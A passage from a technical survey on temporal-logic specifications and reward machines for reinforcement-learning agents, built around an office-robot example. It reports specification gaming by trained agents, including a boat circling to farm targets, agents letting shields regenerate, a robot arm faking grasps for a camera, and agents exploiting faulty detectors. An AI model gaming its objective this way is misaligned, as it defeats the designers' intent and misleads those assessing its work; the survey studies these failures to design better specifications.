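# Temporal-logic specifications for planning and reinforcement-learning agents

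## What a temporal-logic specification is and what it is meant to prevent

A temporal-logic specification is a formula that defines which sequences of events count as success for an agent, such as a robot, a planning program or a program that learns by trial and error. The formula combines statements about a single moment, such as "the robot is in the office", with operators for time, such as "eventually" and "always". Designers of learning agents more often set the task through a reward, a number that the agent receives after each action and learns to accumulate. A temporal-logic formula either replaces the reward or generates it. Researchers who favour formulas hope that a person can understand the task by reading the formula and that the agent will find fewer ways to earn credit without doing the task, although the second is much harder to check.

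### Environments, policies and traces

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). In the form given by Alechina and Logan, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, it has a finite set of states S with an initial state s₀, a finite set of actions A, a transition function p, a reward function r and a discount factor γ. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives the reward r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action alone, whatever happened before. A policy π tells the agent which action to take (possibly at random), given the state and, where needed, the history. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

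E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ],

where a γ below 1 makes late rewards worth less than early ones. The agent does not know p and has to find its way by trying actions.

To apply a formula to an environment, the designer picks a finite set of atomic propositions, each true or false at every moment, and a labelling function L that maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. A run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, … produces the trace L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, and the formula is evaluated on that trace. Two runs with the same trace either both satisfy the formula or both violate it, even if they pass through different states.

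The detour through labels has a practical benefit. A reward function belongs to one particular set of states and actions, as Bansal, in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, points out, whereas a logical specification refers only to propositions and carries over to any MDP that has labels for them. The agent's aim changes too. In place of expected return it maximises the satisfaction probability,

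J_φ(π) = the probability that a run of π produces a trace satisfying φ.

Take an office robot as the running example. Its vocabulary has three propositions: *coffee* is true at the step when the robot picks up a cup at the machine, *office* is true while the robot is in the office, and *vase* is true once the vase in the corridor is broken. The robot should fetch the coffee, then reach the office, and never break the vase:

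φ = F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬vase

### Reading the formula

This formula belongs to linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic of infinite traces. LTL adds four operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→). Write σ for a trace and σᵢ for the set of propositions true at step i. Then, at step i of σ:

- a proposition p holds if p is in σᵢ;
- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds at step i + 1;
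- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds at some step j ≥ i;
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds at every step j ≥ i;
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. Of the temporal operators, only X and U are necessary, since F φ abbreviates "true U φ" and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ. "Eventually" includes the present moment, so F office holds when the robot is in the office. The "until" formula φ U ψ fails if ψ never holds, even if φ holds forever.

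Nesting temporal operators specifies the order of events. The formula F coffee ∧ F office requires both events in any order, while F(coffee ∧ F office) requires office to hold at the same step as coffee or at a later one. The position of the negation matters in a prohibition. If vase means that the vase is broken, G ¬vase requires that it is never broken, but ¬G vase requires only that it is whole at some step, so a robot could satisfy the formula and still break the vase later.

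Here are three short traces. We assume the robot halts after step 3, so the last column repeats forever and each trace is infinite.

| Trace | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | coffee | nothing | office |
| B | nothing | office | coffee | nothing |
| C | nothing | coffee | vase | office, vase |

In trace A, the robot picks up coffee at step 1, and office holds at step 3. So coffee ∧ F office holds at step 1, and F(coffee ∧ F office) holds at step 0. Trace A also has no step with vase, so it satisfies φ.

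In trace B, the only step with coffee is step 2, and the robot never enters the office at step 2 or later, so the first half of φ fails, although the vase is intact. Trace B does satisfy the weaker formula F coffee ∧ F office.

Trace C satisfies the first half of φ for the same reason as trace A. But vase is true at step 2, so G ¬vase is false at step 0. That makes φ false there too, so the trace gets no credit for the delivery at step 3.

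### When the trace ends

Real tasks usually end. LTLf is for such tasks, and it keeps the syntax of LTL but interprets it over finite traces. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi define F, G and U over the steps up to the last one, and X φ holds at a step only if there is a next step and φ holds there. Every formula of the form X φ is therefore false at the last step, including both X office and X ¬office. The formula ¬X true is true only at the last step, so De Giacomo and Vardi use it to define *Last*, a marker for the end of the trace.

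The verdicts on traces A, B and C stay the same if each trace ends at step 3, but other formulas change meaning on finite traces. On infinite traces, G F office describes a patrol in which the robot keeps returning to the office forever, while F G office means that from some point on it stays there. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on finite traces both formulas require only that the last step satisfies office. If a designer writes a patrol in LTL and then trains the robot in episodes of fixed length, the formula requires only that the robot be in the office at the last step of each episode.

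### "Never" and "eventually"

φ combines a safety requirement with a liveness requirement. The safety requirement is G ¬vase, meaning that something bad must never happen. A run that violates it does so at a definite step, and nothing later can undo the violation. F(coffee ∧ F office) is a liveness requirement, which says that something good must happen at some time. No finite stretch of an infinite run is enough to violate it. If trace B had gone on differently after step 3, and the robot had carried its cup to the office at step 400, the trace would have satisfied the liveness requirement.

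Neither kind of property is enough by itself. A robot that never moves satisfies G ¬vase, and a robot that hits the vase on its way can still satisfy the delivery clause, F office. Because F office has no deadline, a delivery next year satisfies this liveness property as fully as one in the next minute. The distinction between safety and liveness is less sharp on finite traces, where the end of the trace settles every "eventually". For that reason, De Giacomo and Vardi warn that "liveness" is not quite the right word there.

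The pair comes from the verification of computer programs. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, argued that the prevailing notions of program correctness reduce to two. One is invariance, meaning that a property holds throughout an execution, such as two processes never being in their critical sections together. The other is eventuality, meaning that one situation will eventually follow another, such as an operating system granting every request it receives. His general model covered any system that moves in discrete steps, and he mentioned programs for driving robots in passing, but his examples were all software. Manna and Pnueli (1981), in *Verification of Concurrent Programs*, developed temporal logic further as a framework for reasoning about sequences of program states. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, extended the approach to rewards by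 attaching numerical values to temporal formulas about the past. They also used the example of an agent delivering coffee, which should earn a reward for a delivery only if somebody had recently asked for one. A reward that depends only on the current state cannot express this unless the state records the request, and their algorithm added that record automatically. Researchers began using the idea in reinforcement learning in the mid-2010s. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, traces one line of work to a 2014 method by Sadigh and colleagues. Other methods soon followed, including Li, Vasile and Belta's temporal-logic rewards and Littman and colleagues' geometric LTL, both in 2017.

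### Specification gaming

Temporal-logic specifications were attractive partly because of a known problem with rewards. An agent can meet an objective as written while defeating the intent of the person who wrote it. This is called specification gaming, and also reward hacking or reward gaming when the objective is a reward.

In the best-known case, Dario Amodei and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoastRunners, in which players race boats round a course and earn points by hitting targets along the way. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way* that the researchers used the game's score as the reward and assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way up the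 track, but the agent scored about 20 percent more on average than human players, without having to finish the course.

The learning algorithm worked correctly. The agent received reward for hitting targets, and the targets came back, so the best policy was to stay near them. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a designer cannot judge a reward function by reading it alone, because whether it has a loophole depends on the layout of the environment. With no lagoon, or with the targets elsewhere, the same reward might have produced a boat that raced. They report a similar loop from StarCraft II, where agents received reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemy units regenerate their shields, and the agents learned to let them recover and then hit them again.

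In both cases the agent found a reward it could collect repeatedly. A careless reward function for the office robot would have the same flaw. Suppose the designer gives 1 point for each cup picked up and 10 for a delivery, which ends the run, and deducts 10 for a broken vase. With γ = 0.99, a robot that stays at the coffee machine and picks up a cup every second step collects about 50 points over an endless run, while one that fetches and delivers a single cup gets at most 11.

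### The claim, and where error can remain

The rest of the work has to test the claim that a temporal-logic formula leaves less room for gaming than a hand-written reward. Alechina and Logan list reduced reward gaming among the benefits of declarative specifications. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) give a reason why something like this claim might be true. They argue that reward engineering mixes up two problems: stating what the agent should accomplish and choosing rewards that help it learn. Every reward added to help learning also becomes part of the task's definition, whether or not the designer intended it. Their example is a warehouse robot with the specification "Eventually g ∧ Always ¬o", where g is the target location and o is an obstacle. This has much the same form as the office formula without the coffee requirement.

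The structure of a formula speaks for the claim as well. Satisfaction is a matter of yes or no, so a second cup of coffee adds nothing to the first, and hovering at the machine is worth exactly zero. The formula φ also contains no rate of exchange between vases and deliveries, while the reward above makes a broken vase worth one delivery. (The price of this strictness is that a robot which has already broken the vase has no reason left, under φ, to bring the coffee.)

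Alechina and Logan test the idea on a small gridworld version of the boat race, taken from Leike and colleagues' *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and a learning agent discovers that it can shuttle back and forth on a single tile. In place of the reward they propose four clauses joined by "and", one for each arrow. The first is

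G(up → X(¬up U right)),

which means that after the "up" tile the boat must not touch that tile again before it has reached the "right" tile. The other clauses lead from right to down, from down to left and from left back to up. Shuttling on one tile now violates the specification at once, so for this exploit the formula does what its authors wanted.

The formula also has a flaw. Each clause begins with a condition, so a boat that never enters an arrow tile satisfies the whole formula while drifting in a corner. Over infinite traces, adding F up fixes this, because the boat then has to start the circuit and keep going round. Over finite traces, the problem is worse. Every arrow tile the boat touches must be followed by another, so any episode in which the boat races at all counts as a violation, and only the idle boat passes. These faults don't make the formula inferior to the reward, because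 a reader can find them on paper, whereas the lagoon in CoastRunners was discovered when the agent used it. But what the designer wrote can still differ from what the designer wanted, whether in the propositions, the formula built on them, or the conversion of the formula into something that an agent optimises.

Bansal describes a fixed set of propositions and a labelling function as a common assumption in the theory, and the satisfaction probability is only as meaningful as those labels. On a physical robot, the labels come from a detector, which may be a sensor, a program or a trained classifier, and an agent can learn to cause detector errors. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot arm whose reward came from people watching it on video. It learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. If a proposition *grasped* relied on the same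 camera view, it would be labelled true at that moment, and F *grasped* would hold.

A formula can also be wrong even if all its propositions are defined correctly. In the office example, *coffee* is true when the robot picks up the cup, but φ does not require the robot to still be holding a full cup when it reaches the office, so a robot that drops the cup on the way satisfies φ. A robot that knocks over a lamp also satisfies φ, because no proposition refers to lamps. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, 2026) lists "coarse or under-specified logical formulas" among the things that often limit the approach in practice.

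The conversion is the least visible of the three. Most learning algorithms maximise discounted reward, so many methods first translate the formula into a reward, and the translation can change the task. Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate this with a small MDP and the goal "eventually reach s₁". One action, the gamble, reaches s₁ at the next step with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the agent permanently stuck elsewhere. The other leads to a waiting state from which the agent moves to s₁ with a small probability ε at each step. Waiting satisfies the goal with probability 1, the gamble with probability 0.5. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step spent in s₁. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.005, their expressions give a return of 49.5 for the gamble and about 32.8 for waiting, so a learner that correctly maximises discounted reward chooses the gamble. A discount factor closer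 to 1 would reverse the order here, but for every discount factor there is an ε small enough to restore it, and the learner does not know ε in advance. The general result, which they take from work by Alur and colleagues, is that when the MDP is unknown, some specifications over infinite runs have no discounted reward whose optimal policy is guaranteed to be optimal for the specification. Published methods have had this problem. According to Shao, later work proved that the simple discounted reward in Sadigh and colleagues' method does not guarantee an optimal policy.

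With a fixed horizon of H steps, the difficulty disappears in theory. If the agent gets a reward of 1 after step H when the run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, the best policy for the reward is also the best policy for the formula. But the agent learns nothing until it succeeds by accident. In the dungeon game NetHack, winning is easy to detect, but Dharna and colleagues note that it is so rare that a reward for winning alone provides no usable signal, and researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of heading for the goal. A designer who converts a long formula into a reward faces the same pressure to reward partial progress. Some ways of doing so provably leave the optimal policy unchanged, but the others bring back the kind of objective that sent the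 boat into the lagoon.

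## Choosing a specification language

LTL and LTLf divide runs into those that satisfy the formula and those that violate it. That is enough for many tasks, and the choice between the two then depends on whether the task ever ends. LTL works less well when the office robot should deliver coffee within a minute, pass the vase at a safe distance, and still deliver if the vase has already fallen. It can express the deadline only by counting steps with dozens of nested "next" operators, and the distance only if somebody hides a threshold inside a proposition such as *near vase*. No LTL formula can rank a delivery after an accident below a clean one but above no delivery at all. The other languages add these missing features, but with most of them the result is no longer a plain yes or no.

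### Signal temporal logic and the robustness score

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a temporal logic over real-valued signals, such as a distance or a speed, with explicit time intervals. Its basic statements are inequalities, and each temporal operator carries an interval. For the last leg of the delivery, with distances in metres and time in seconds, a designer could write

ψ = F[0,60] (d_desk < 0.5) ∧ G[0,60] (d_vase > 0.3).

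The robot must come within half a metre of the desk at some moment in the next minute, and it must stay more than 30 centimetres from the vase for the whole minute.

STL also has a robustness score ρ, a number that says by how wide a margin a run satisfies or violates the formula. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, give the usual definition, which builds the score from the inside of the formula outwards:

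- for an inequality f > b, ρ is f − b, and for f < b it is b − f;
- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the minimum of the two scores, "or" the maximum;
- "always" takes the minimum over its interval, "eventually" the maximum;
- for φ₁ U φ₂, take each moment t′ in the interval, find the minimum of the score of φ₂ at t′ and the scores of φ₁ up to t′, and keep the largest result.

A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, a negative one that it violates it. Here are three runs scored on ψ:

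| Run | Closest to desk | Closest to vase | "Eventually" clause | "Always" clause | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow pass | 0.1 m | 0.35 m | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wide pass | 0.1 m | 0.7 m | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Too close | 0.1 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The score is attractive for a learning agent because it distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt. But maximising the mean score can favour a policy that violates the specification more often. Suppose policy P makes the narrow pass on every run, so it always satisfies ψ and scores 0.05. Policy Q makes the wide pass on half its runs, scoring 0.4, and comes too close on the other half, scoring −0.1. Q violates ψ on half its runs, but its mean score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.15, so a learner that maximises the mean will choose Q over P.

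Maximising the satisfaction probability and maximising the expected robustness are therefore different objectives, and Gómez Ruiz and colleagues note that earlier work posed them as separate learning problems. A designer can recover the satisfaction probability by counting every positive score as 1 and every other score as 0, but this discards the gradation that made the score useful. The score also depends on units. If the designer measures d_vase in centimetres and leaves d_desk in metres, ψ keeps its meaning, but the two clauses now have different weights in the minimum, so a different policy may score highest.

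Another difficulty is that the score is defined only for a finished run. Before the run ends, a monitoring program can only compute an interval that is certain to contain the final score. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues find these intermediate values of little use for formulas that span a whole episode, and they prefer formulas with short horizons for guiding the agent during training.

### Truncated LTL and the toast experiment

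STL attaches a time bound to every temporal operator, which is one reason Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) proposed an alternative, truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*. In their example, a robot has to put a beer in the fridge. The exact time it takes to open the door doesn't matter, but in STL the designer has to set a limit for each step, and a limit that is too tight for the robot's motors makes a feasible task impossible. LTLf has no such limits, but it has no robustness score either. TLTL uses inequalities over states, allows finite runs of any length without compulsory deadlines, and has a robustness score built from minima and maxima, as in STL. It also adds an operator "then", where φ T ψ requires φ to hold at least once before ψ does.

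They presented the language as an answer to reward hacking. In their example, taken from Amodei and colleagues, a robot earns a reward each time it cleans up a mess, so it may learn to make messes first. They argued that a higher hand-written reward does not guarantee that the agent has done the task better, whereas a positive robustness score guarantees that the run satisfies the formula. The designer writes the formula, and the reward is computed from it automatically.

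The experiments tested only whether such a reward helps a robot learn. In simulation, an arm with three joints had to reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles and, in a harder task, visit three goals in a fixed order. Li and colleagues compared the robustness score with a reward that gave fixed amounts for goals and collisions, and with a distance-based reward whose weights they had tuned. On the first task, the robustness score and the tuned reward did about equally well. On the second, the robustness score did much better than both alternatives, and the arm learned nothing useful from the fixed rewards, which it rarely received. These comparisons measured performance by the robustness score itself, which favours the agent trained on it.

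The physical test does not have this weakness. A Baxter robot, a two-armed industrial machine, had to put a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula was

G ¬(table ∨ toaster) ∧ F slot ∧ (closed U slot) ∧ G(slot → X G open),

so the gripper had to avoid the table and the body of the toaster, reach the slot, stay closed until then and stay open afterwards. After training, the robot succeeded in all ten trials. With a hand-tuned reward made of weighted distances it failed to learn the task, because it never got the timing of the gripper right. Li and colleagues explain the difference by the minimum in the score: at any moment only the worst-satisfied clause counts, so the agent works on whatever is holding it back. They add that this works only if the clauses have comparable scales, and they had to adjust the scales by hand.

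The experiment is weak evidence that a temporal-logic specification prevents reward hacking. The comparison reward failed because its weights were hard to balance, not because the agent exploited a loophole. The formula does have a loophole. The researchers did not track the bread, so no clause mentions it, and a robot with an empty gripper could satisfy every clause. The formula for the simulated task has a subtler gap. It contains F G (d_goal < 0.2), which Li and colleagues read as "eventually always stay" at the goal. But on a finite run, F G is true whenever its condition holds at the last step. The score also depends only on the last step, because the maximum over all starting points of the minimum from there to the end equals the value at the end, so the arm earned nothing extra for arriving early and staying.

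### Reward machines

A designer who wants several grades of success can also keep numerical rewards and change the way of writing them. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, start from the fact that somebody has to program the reward function, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads propositions and pays out rewards on its transitions. It consists of

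- a finite set of machine states, with one initial state and possibly some terminal ones;
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes the current machine state and the set of true propositions and returns the next machine state;
- a reward function δᵣ, which in the simple version takes the same two inputs and returns a number. (In the general version, each machine state comes with a whole reward function over environment transitions.)

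Two ordinary states and two terminal states are enough for the office task. This assumes the coffee machine is outside the office, so *coffee* and *office* never hold at the same step.

| Machine state | True at this step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee yet | vase | broken (terminal) | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, not vase | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁, coffee fetched | vase | broken (terminal) | 0 |
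| u₁ | office, not vase | delivered (terminal) | 1 |
| u₁ | neither | u₁ | 0 |

On trace A from the previous section, the machine moves to u₁ at step 1 and gives a reward of 1 at step 3. On trace B, the early visit to the office has no effect, and the machine moves to u₁ at step 2 but never gives a reward. On trace C, it stops at step 2, when the vase breaks. The reward depends on history only through the machine state, so an agent that observes both the environment state and the machine state needs no other memory.

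The machine is close to φ but not identical to it. It stops at the delivery, so breaking a vase on the way back carries no penalty, even though it would violate G ¬vase. Discounting also makes an early delivery worth more than a late one, while φ does not distinguish between them.

In return, the designer can express degrees of success. Instead of stopping when the vase breaks, the reward machine could move to further states in which a delivery still gives a reward of 0.3, so the robot would have a reason to bring the coffee after the accident. But the earlier errors are still possible. A reward machine that gives a point at every *coffee* event is valid, and its agent will hover at the coffee machine as before. A false *coffee* label also triggers the same transition as a true one.

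Toro Icarte and colleagues state exactly which rewards a reward machine can express. A reward that depends only on the current transition needs just one machine state. A reward machine can also express a reward that depends on history if a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish the relevant histories. It cannot express a reward that depends on counting an unbounded number of visits to some state, because it has only finitely many states of its own.

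Gómez Ruiz and colleagues combine reward machines with STL. The machine changes state when the robustness of a short STL formula passes a threshold, for instance when a car has kept too little distance for some time. They argue that translating a whole temporal formula into a machine tends to produce a large automaton in which a reader can no longer recognise the task, while a small machine with STL events stays readable. This claim still needs to be tested with readers. Several machines can run side by side, and the agent receives the weighted sum of their rewards. The weights determine how the agent trades one goal against another, which φ did not specify.

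### Quantitative LTLf monitors

An LTLf formula can serve as a reward through a Boolean monitor, a machine that gives a reward of 0 until the run has satisfied the formula and 1 afterwards. On a long task, the agent then learns nothing for a long time. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) keeps the syntax of LTLf but replaces true and false with degrees between 0 and 1. The labelling function gives each proposition a degree, "not" turns v into 1 − v, and "and" takes the minimum. "Eventually" takes the maximum over the run, and "always" takes the minimum. If all labels are 0 or 1, this is ordinary LTLf.

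Adalat and Belardinelli's monitor is a finite-state machine with registers, which store numbers such as the highest value of a subformula so far. At every step it updates the registers and gives the agent a reward equal to the current degree of satisfaction multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses. The number of monitor states and transitions grows linearly with the length of the formula. For safety formulas, which are identified by their syntax, a violation fixes the reward at zero or at a penalty for the rest of the run. Adalat and Belardinelli report that, in experiments, agents trained with quantitative monitors completed the task at least as well as those trained with Boolean monitors, and in some environments did better and converged faster. In some cases they also outperformed agents trained with hand-written rewards.

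The gain depends on labels having useful degrees of truth, and those degrees can mislead. Suppose the coffee machine and the office are 20 metres apart, and the designer makes *coffee* and *office* each fall from 1 at their own location to 0 at the other. A robot that idles at the midpoint has 0.5 for both, so F(coffee ∧ F office) has the value 0.5. A robot that has fetched the coffee and carried it halfway also gets 0.5, and one that has just picked up the cup gets 0. STL would give the idle robot a negative score, which marks failure, whereas on a scale from 0 to 1 only a value of 1 separates success from failure.

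### What each language can express

These trade-offs raise the question of whether one language can express everything the others can. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) answers it for 17 formalisms, or ways of stating an objective. The paper defines an objective as a ranking of all the policies in an environment from best to worst, with ties allowed. An LTL formula ranks policies by their probability of satisfying it, and a reward machine ranks them by expected discounted return. Formalism X is at least as expressive as formalism Y if, in every environment, X can produce every ranking that Y can. The paper compares whole rankings and not just the best policies because an agent in training often never finds the best policy, so the objective also has to rank the mediocre ones.

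The 17 include LTL, reward machines and limit-average rewards. Limit-average rewards rank policies by their long-run mean reward per step, without discounting. For any two of these three, each can express a ranking that the other cannot.

LTL can express some tasks that reward machines cannot, even in an environment with only two states. Suppose the agent starts in a safe state, where one action keeps it there and another moves it permanently to a trap, and its policy chooses the trap with probability α at each step. The formula "never enter the trap" gives the policy with α = 0 the value 1. Every other policy gets 0, because over an infinite run any α above 0 leads to the trap with certainty. No reward machine can produce this ranking, because discounted return changes smoothly with the policy. With γ = 0.99 and 1 point for each step in the safe state, the policy with α = 0 gets a return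 of 100 and one with α = 0.0001 gets about 99. For the office robot, this means that G ¬vase, read over an endless run, gives the value 0 both to a policy with a one-in-ten-thousand risk of breaking the vase at each step and to one that breaks it deliberately.

Reward machines can also express some policy rankings that LTL cannot. In an environment with one state and three actions, for example, a designer may want to rank always taking the first action above always taking the second, and always taking the second above always taking the third. A reward machine with a single state can express this ranking by assigning the actions rewards of 1, 0 and −1. LTL cannot, because each policy produces one fixed run and a formula is either true or false of a run, so at least two of the three policies must get the same value.

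Limit-average rewards can express both of these rankings. They cannot distinguish two routes that differ only at the start and then join permanently, because finitely many steps do not change an average over infinitely many. For example, under F coffee, a robot that visits the machine once and then stands in the lobby should rank above one that goes straight to the lobby and stays there, but both receive the same limit average.

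All three formalisms, along with expected robustness, are special cases of a broader one that assigns a number to each run and averages over runs. Subramani and colleagues show that even this broader formalism cannot express the wish that an outcome occur with at least a given probability, with indifference to anything above that, because any number that rewards the outcome also rewards making it more likely. For example, a manager who wants the vase intact in at least 99 percent of runs, and does not care beyond that, cannot express this with any formula, machine or score described here. Some formalisms can express thresholds, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that those at the top of their hierarchy are too hard to optimise in general.

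The comparison covers only memoryless policies, but its results about what a formalism cannot express also hold for policies with memory. A larger idealisation is that Subramani and colleagues use the environment's transitions themselves as the propositions, so a formula can refer correctly to any step the agent might take. This assumes away the labelling problem, including gaps such as the office robot's missing proposition for lamps. The comparison also excludes STL on the grounds that it is equivalent to LTL when time and states are discrete. That is true of STL's yes-or-no results but leaves out its robustness score.

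### Choosing in practice

LTL suits tasks without an end, such as patrols and permanent prohibitions, where its strictness about small repeated risks may be what the designer wants. LTLf is the safer choice for training in episodes, because a finite episode is enough to determine whether a formula holds, and a standard construction turns each formula into a finite automaton. STL is strongest for physical requirements, such as a clearance in metres or a deadline in seconds. TLTL suits similar tasks without a natural deadline. Reward machines are the natural choice when some failures are worse than others and the designer is prepared to put numbers on how bad each one is. Quantitative monitors help when a yes-or-no reward comes too rarely for the agent to learn and the labels have meaningful degrees.

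A designer can use more than one specification language. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that software can translate several formal languages into reward machines, so a designer can write a formula and still give the agent a machine to learn from. Training and assessment can also use different formulas. In the system of Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, short formulas trigger rewards during training, and separate formulas, evaluated over complete episodes, measure the agent's performance.

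## Defining the propositions and building their detectors

Every language in the previous section depends on labels. LTL formulas, LTLf monitors and simple reward machines receive only the set of true propositions at each step. STL and TLTL receive the values of chosen signals, which serve the same purpose. If the labels are incomplete or wrong, switching to another language will not fix the specification.

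### Two runs with the same trace

If two runs have the same trace, every formula gives them the same verdict. If the designer would accept one run and reject the other, no formula can classify both correctly, so the designer has to add a proposition or change what an existing one means.

In two runs, the office robot fetches the coffee at step 1, enters the office at step 3 and leaves the vase alone. At step 2, it steers around a floor lamp in one run and knocks it over in the other. Both runs produce trace A, so φ holds for both, and adding clauses to φ cannot distinguish the runs until *lamp* is defined as a proposition.

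Optimisation can favour knocking over the lamp rather than leave the two routes tied. Suppose the route around the lamp passes close to the vase and breaks it once in 100 runs, while the route through the lamp never touches the vase. If nothing else goes wrong, the first route satisfies φ with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 1, so the best policy for φ knocks over the lamp every time.

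A designer can use the argument to look for missing propositions before training. The designer takes a run that satisfies the formula and asks what changes would make it unacceptable without changing any label. The office robot, for example, could break a lamp, scratch a door or force a colleague to jump aside. Defining one proposition per object soon becomes unmanageable, so the designer may prefer a broad one such as *damage*, which is true if the robot has moved or broken anything except the cup. This proposition covers objects that nobody listed, but its detector is much harder to build than one for a single lamp.

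*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) explicitly requires traces to represent the history faithfully, so that the reward and the end of the task can depend on the trace instead of the full history. This is a sensible condition for a theorem, but on a real robot somebody has to check that it holds.

### Three faults

In the lamp example, a proposition was missing. A proposition can also exist but mean something other than what the designer intended. *Coffee* is true when the robot picks up a cup at the machine, even if the cup is empty. The designer has to fix this by rewriting the definition, for example as "the robot is holding a cup that is at least three-quarters full", because even a perfect detector would report *coffee* for an empty cup under the original definition.

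The remaining fault is a detector error, in which the label differs from what the definition requires. For example, a camera-based detector might identify a white mug on a shelf as the cup on the desk.

A designer can tell a faulty detector from a faulty definition or formula by showing recorded moments to a person who has the written definition. If the person and the detector disagree about a label, the detector has erred. If they agree but the designer objects to the label, the definition is wrong. If the designer accepts every label in a run that satisfies the formula but still rejects the run, either a proposition is missing or the formula is wrong.

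Detector errors can also create the same-trace problem where the definitions had avoided it. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, using a workspace of ten cells in two rows of five. The robot has to bring coffee to the office without entering a cell with an obstacle. The true office is the fourth cell of the lower row, but the robot's faulty estimate also puts an office in the cell above it. They point out that no reward machine over the estimated labels can encode the task. Suppose the robot fetches the coffee and drives to the false office. It should get the reward if it then moves down to the true office, but not if it stands still for a step, and the estimated labels are the same in both cases.

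### A detector with 99 percent accuracy and a policy that never delivers

Test-set accuracy is the usual measure of a detector, but it can be almost worthless for an optimising agent. Suppose the office floor has 100 cells, the formula is F *delivered*, and the detector is right in 99 of them. In the last cell, it outputs "delivered" whenever the robot stands there, perhaps because of a reflection in a glass door. The real delivery involves a crowded corridor and succeeds with probability 0.90, while the robot can reach the false cell with probability 0.98. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, as judged by the detector, will therefore go to the false cell instead of making the delivery.

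| Policy | Detector reads "delivered" | Cup is really delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Take the cup to the desk | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Drive to the false cell | 0.98 | 0 |

An algorithm that maximises the satisfaction probability uses only the middle column, so it chooses the false cell. True success falls from a possible 0.90 to zero. Increasing the share of cells that the detector labels correctly does not necessarily help. With one false cell in 10,000, the detector is 99.99 percent accurate, but the outcome is the same if the robot can still reach that cell with probability 0.98.

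A short calculation shows what kind of accuracy would be enough. Write J(π) for the true satisfaction probability of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for the one according to the detector. The two differ by at most the probability that the detector makes an error somewhere in a run of π. Let π̂ be the policy that looks best to the detector and π* the policy that is truly best, and suppose that for both of them this error probability is at most ε. Then

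J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − ε ≥ Ĵ(π*) − ε ≥ J(π*) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because π̂ maximises Ĵ. So the agent loses at most 2ε, provided the detector is reliable on the runs of π̂, the policy the optimiser picks. The detector's average error over cells does not establish this. In the example, the detector errs on 98 percent of the runs of π̂, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Which detector errors are harmful depends on the clause. The optimiser can benefit from false positives under "eventually delivered" and from false negatives under "never break the vase", such as those that occur at a spot from which the camera cannot see the pieces. A designer who has to trade one kind of error against the other should therefore require stronger evidence to report a goal than to report a prohibited event.

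Random errors are easier to deal with, though an agent can exploit them too. If every reading independently has a 1 percent chance of a false "delivered", a robot that does nothing for 230 steps gets at least one false reading with probability 1 − 0.99²³⁰, or slightly more than 0.90, which is higher than the probability of a real delivery. Requiring three positive readings in a row cuts the chance of a false report at any step to one in a million. This rule doesn't help with the false cell, because the detector makes the same mistake there every time.

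### Experiments with imperfect labels

Researchers have run experiments with both random and repeatable errors, and the results for one kind do not carry over to the other.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, studied agents that have a reward machine for their task but cannot see the true labels when they act, so they have to estimate which state the machine is in. One common method, thresholding, treats a proposition as true if its estimated probability is at least one half and moves the machine accordingly. Another, independent belief updating, keeps a probability for every machine state and updates it at each step as if each reading were new evidence.

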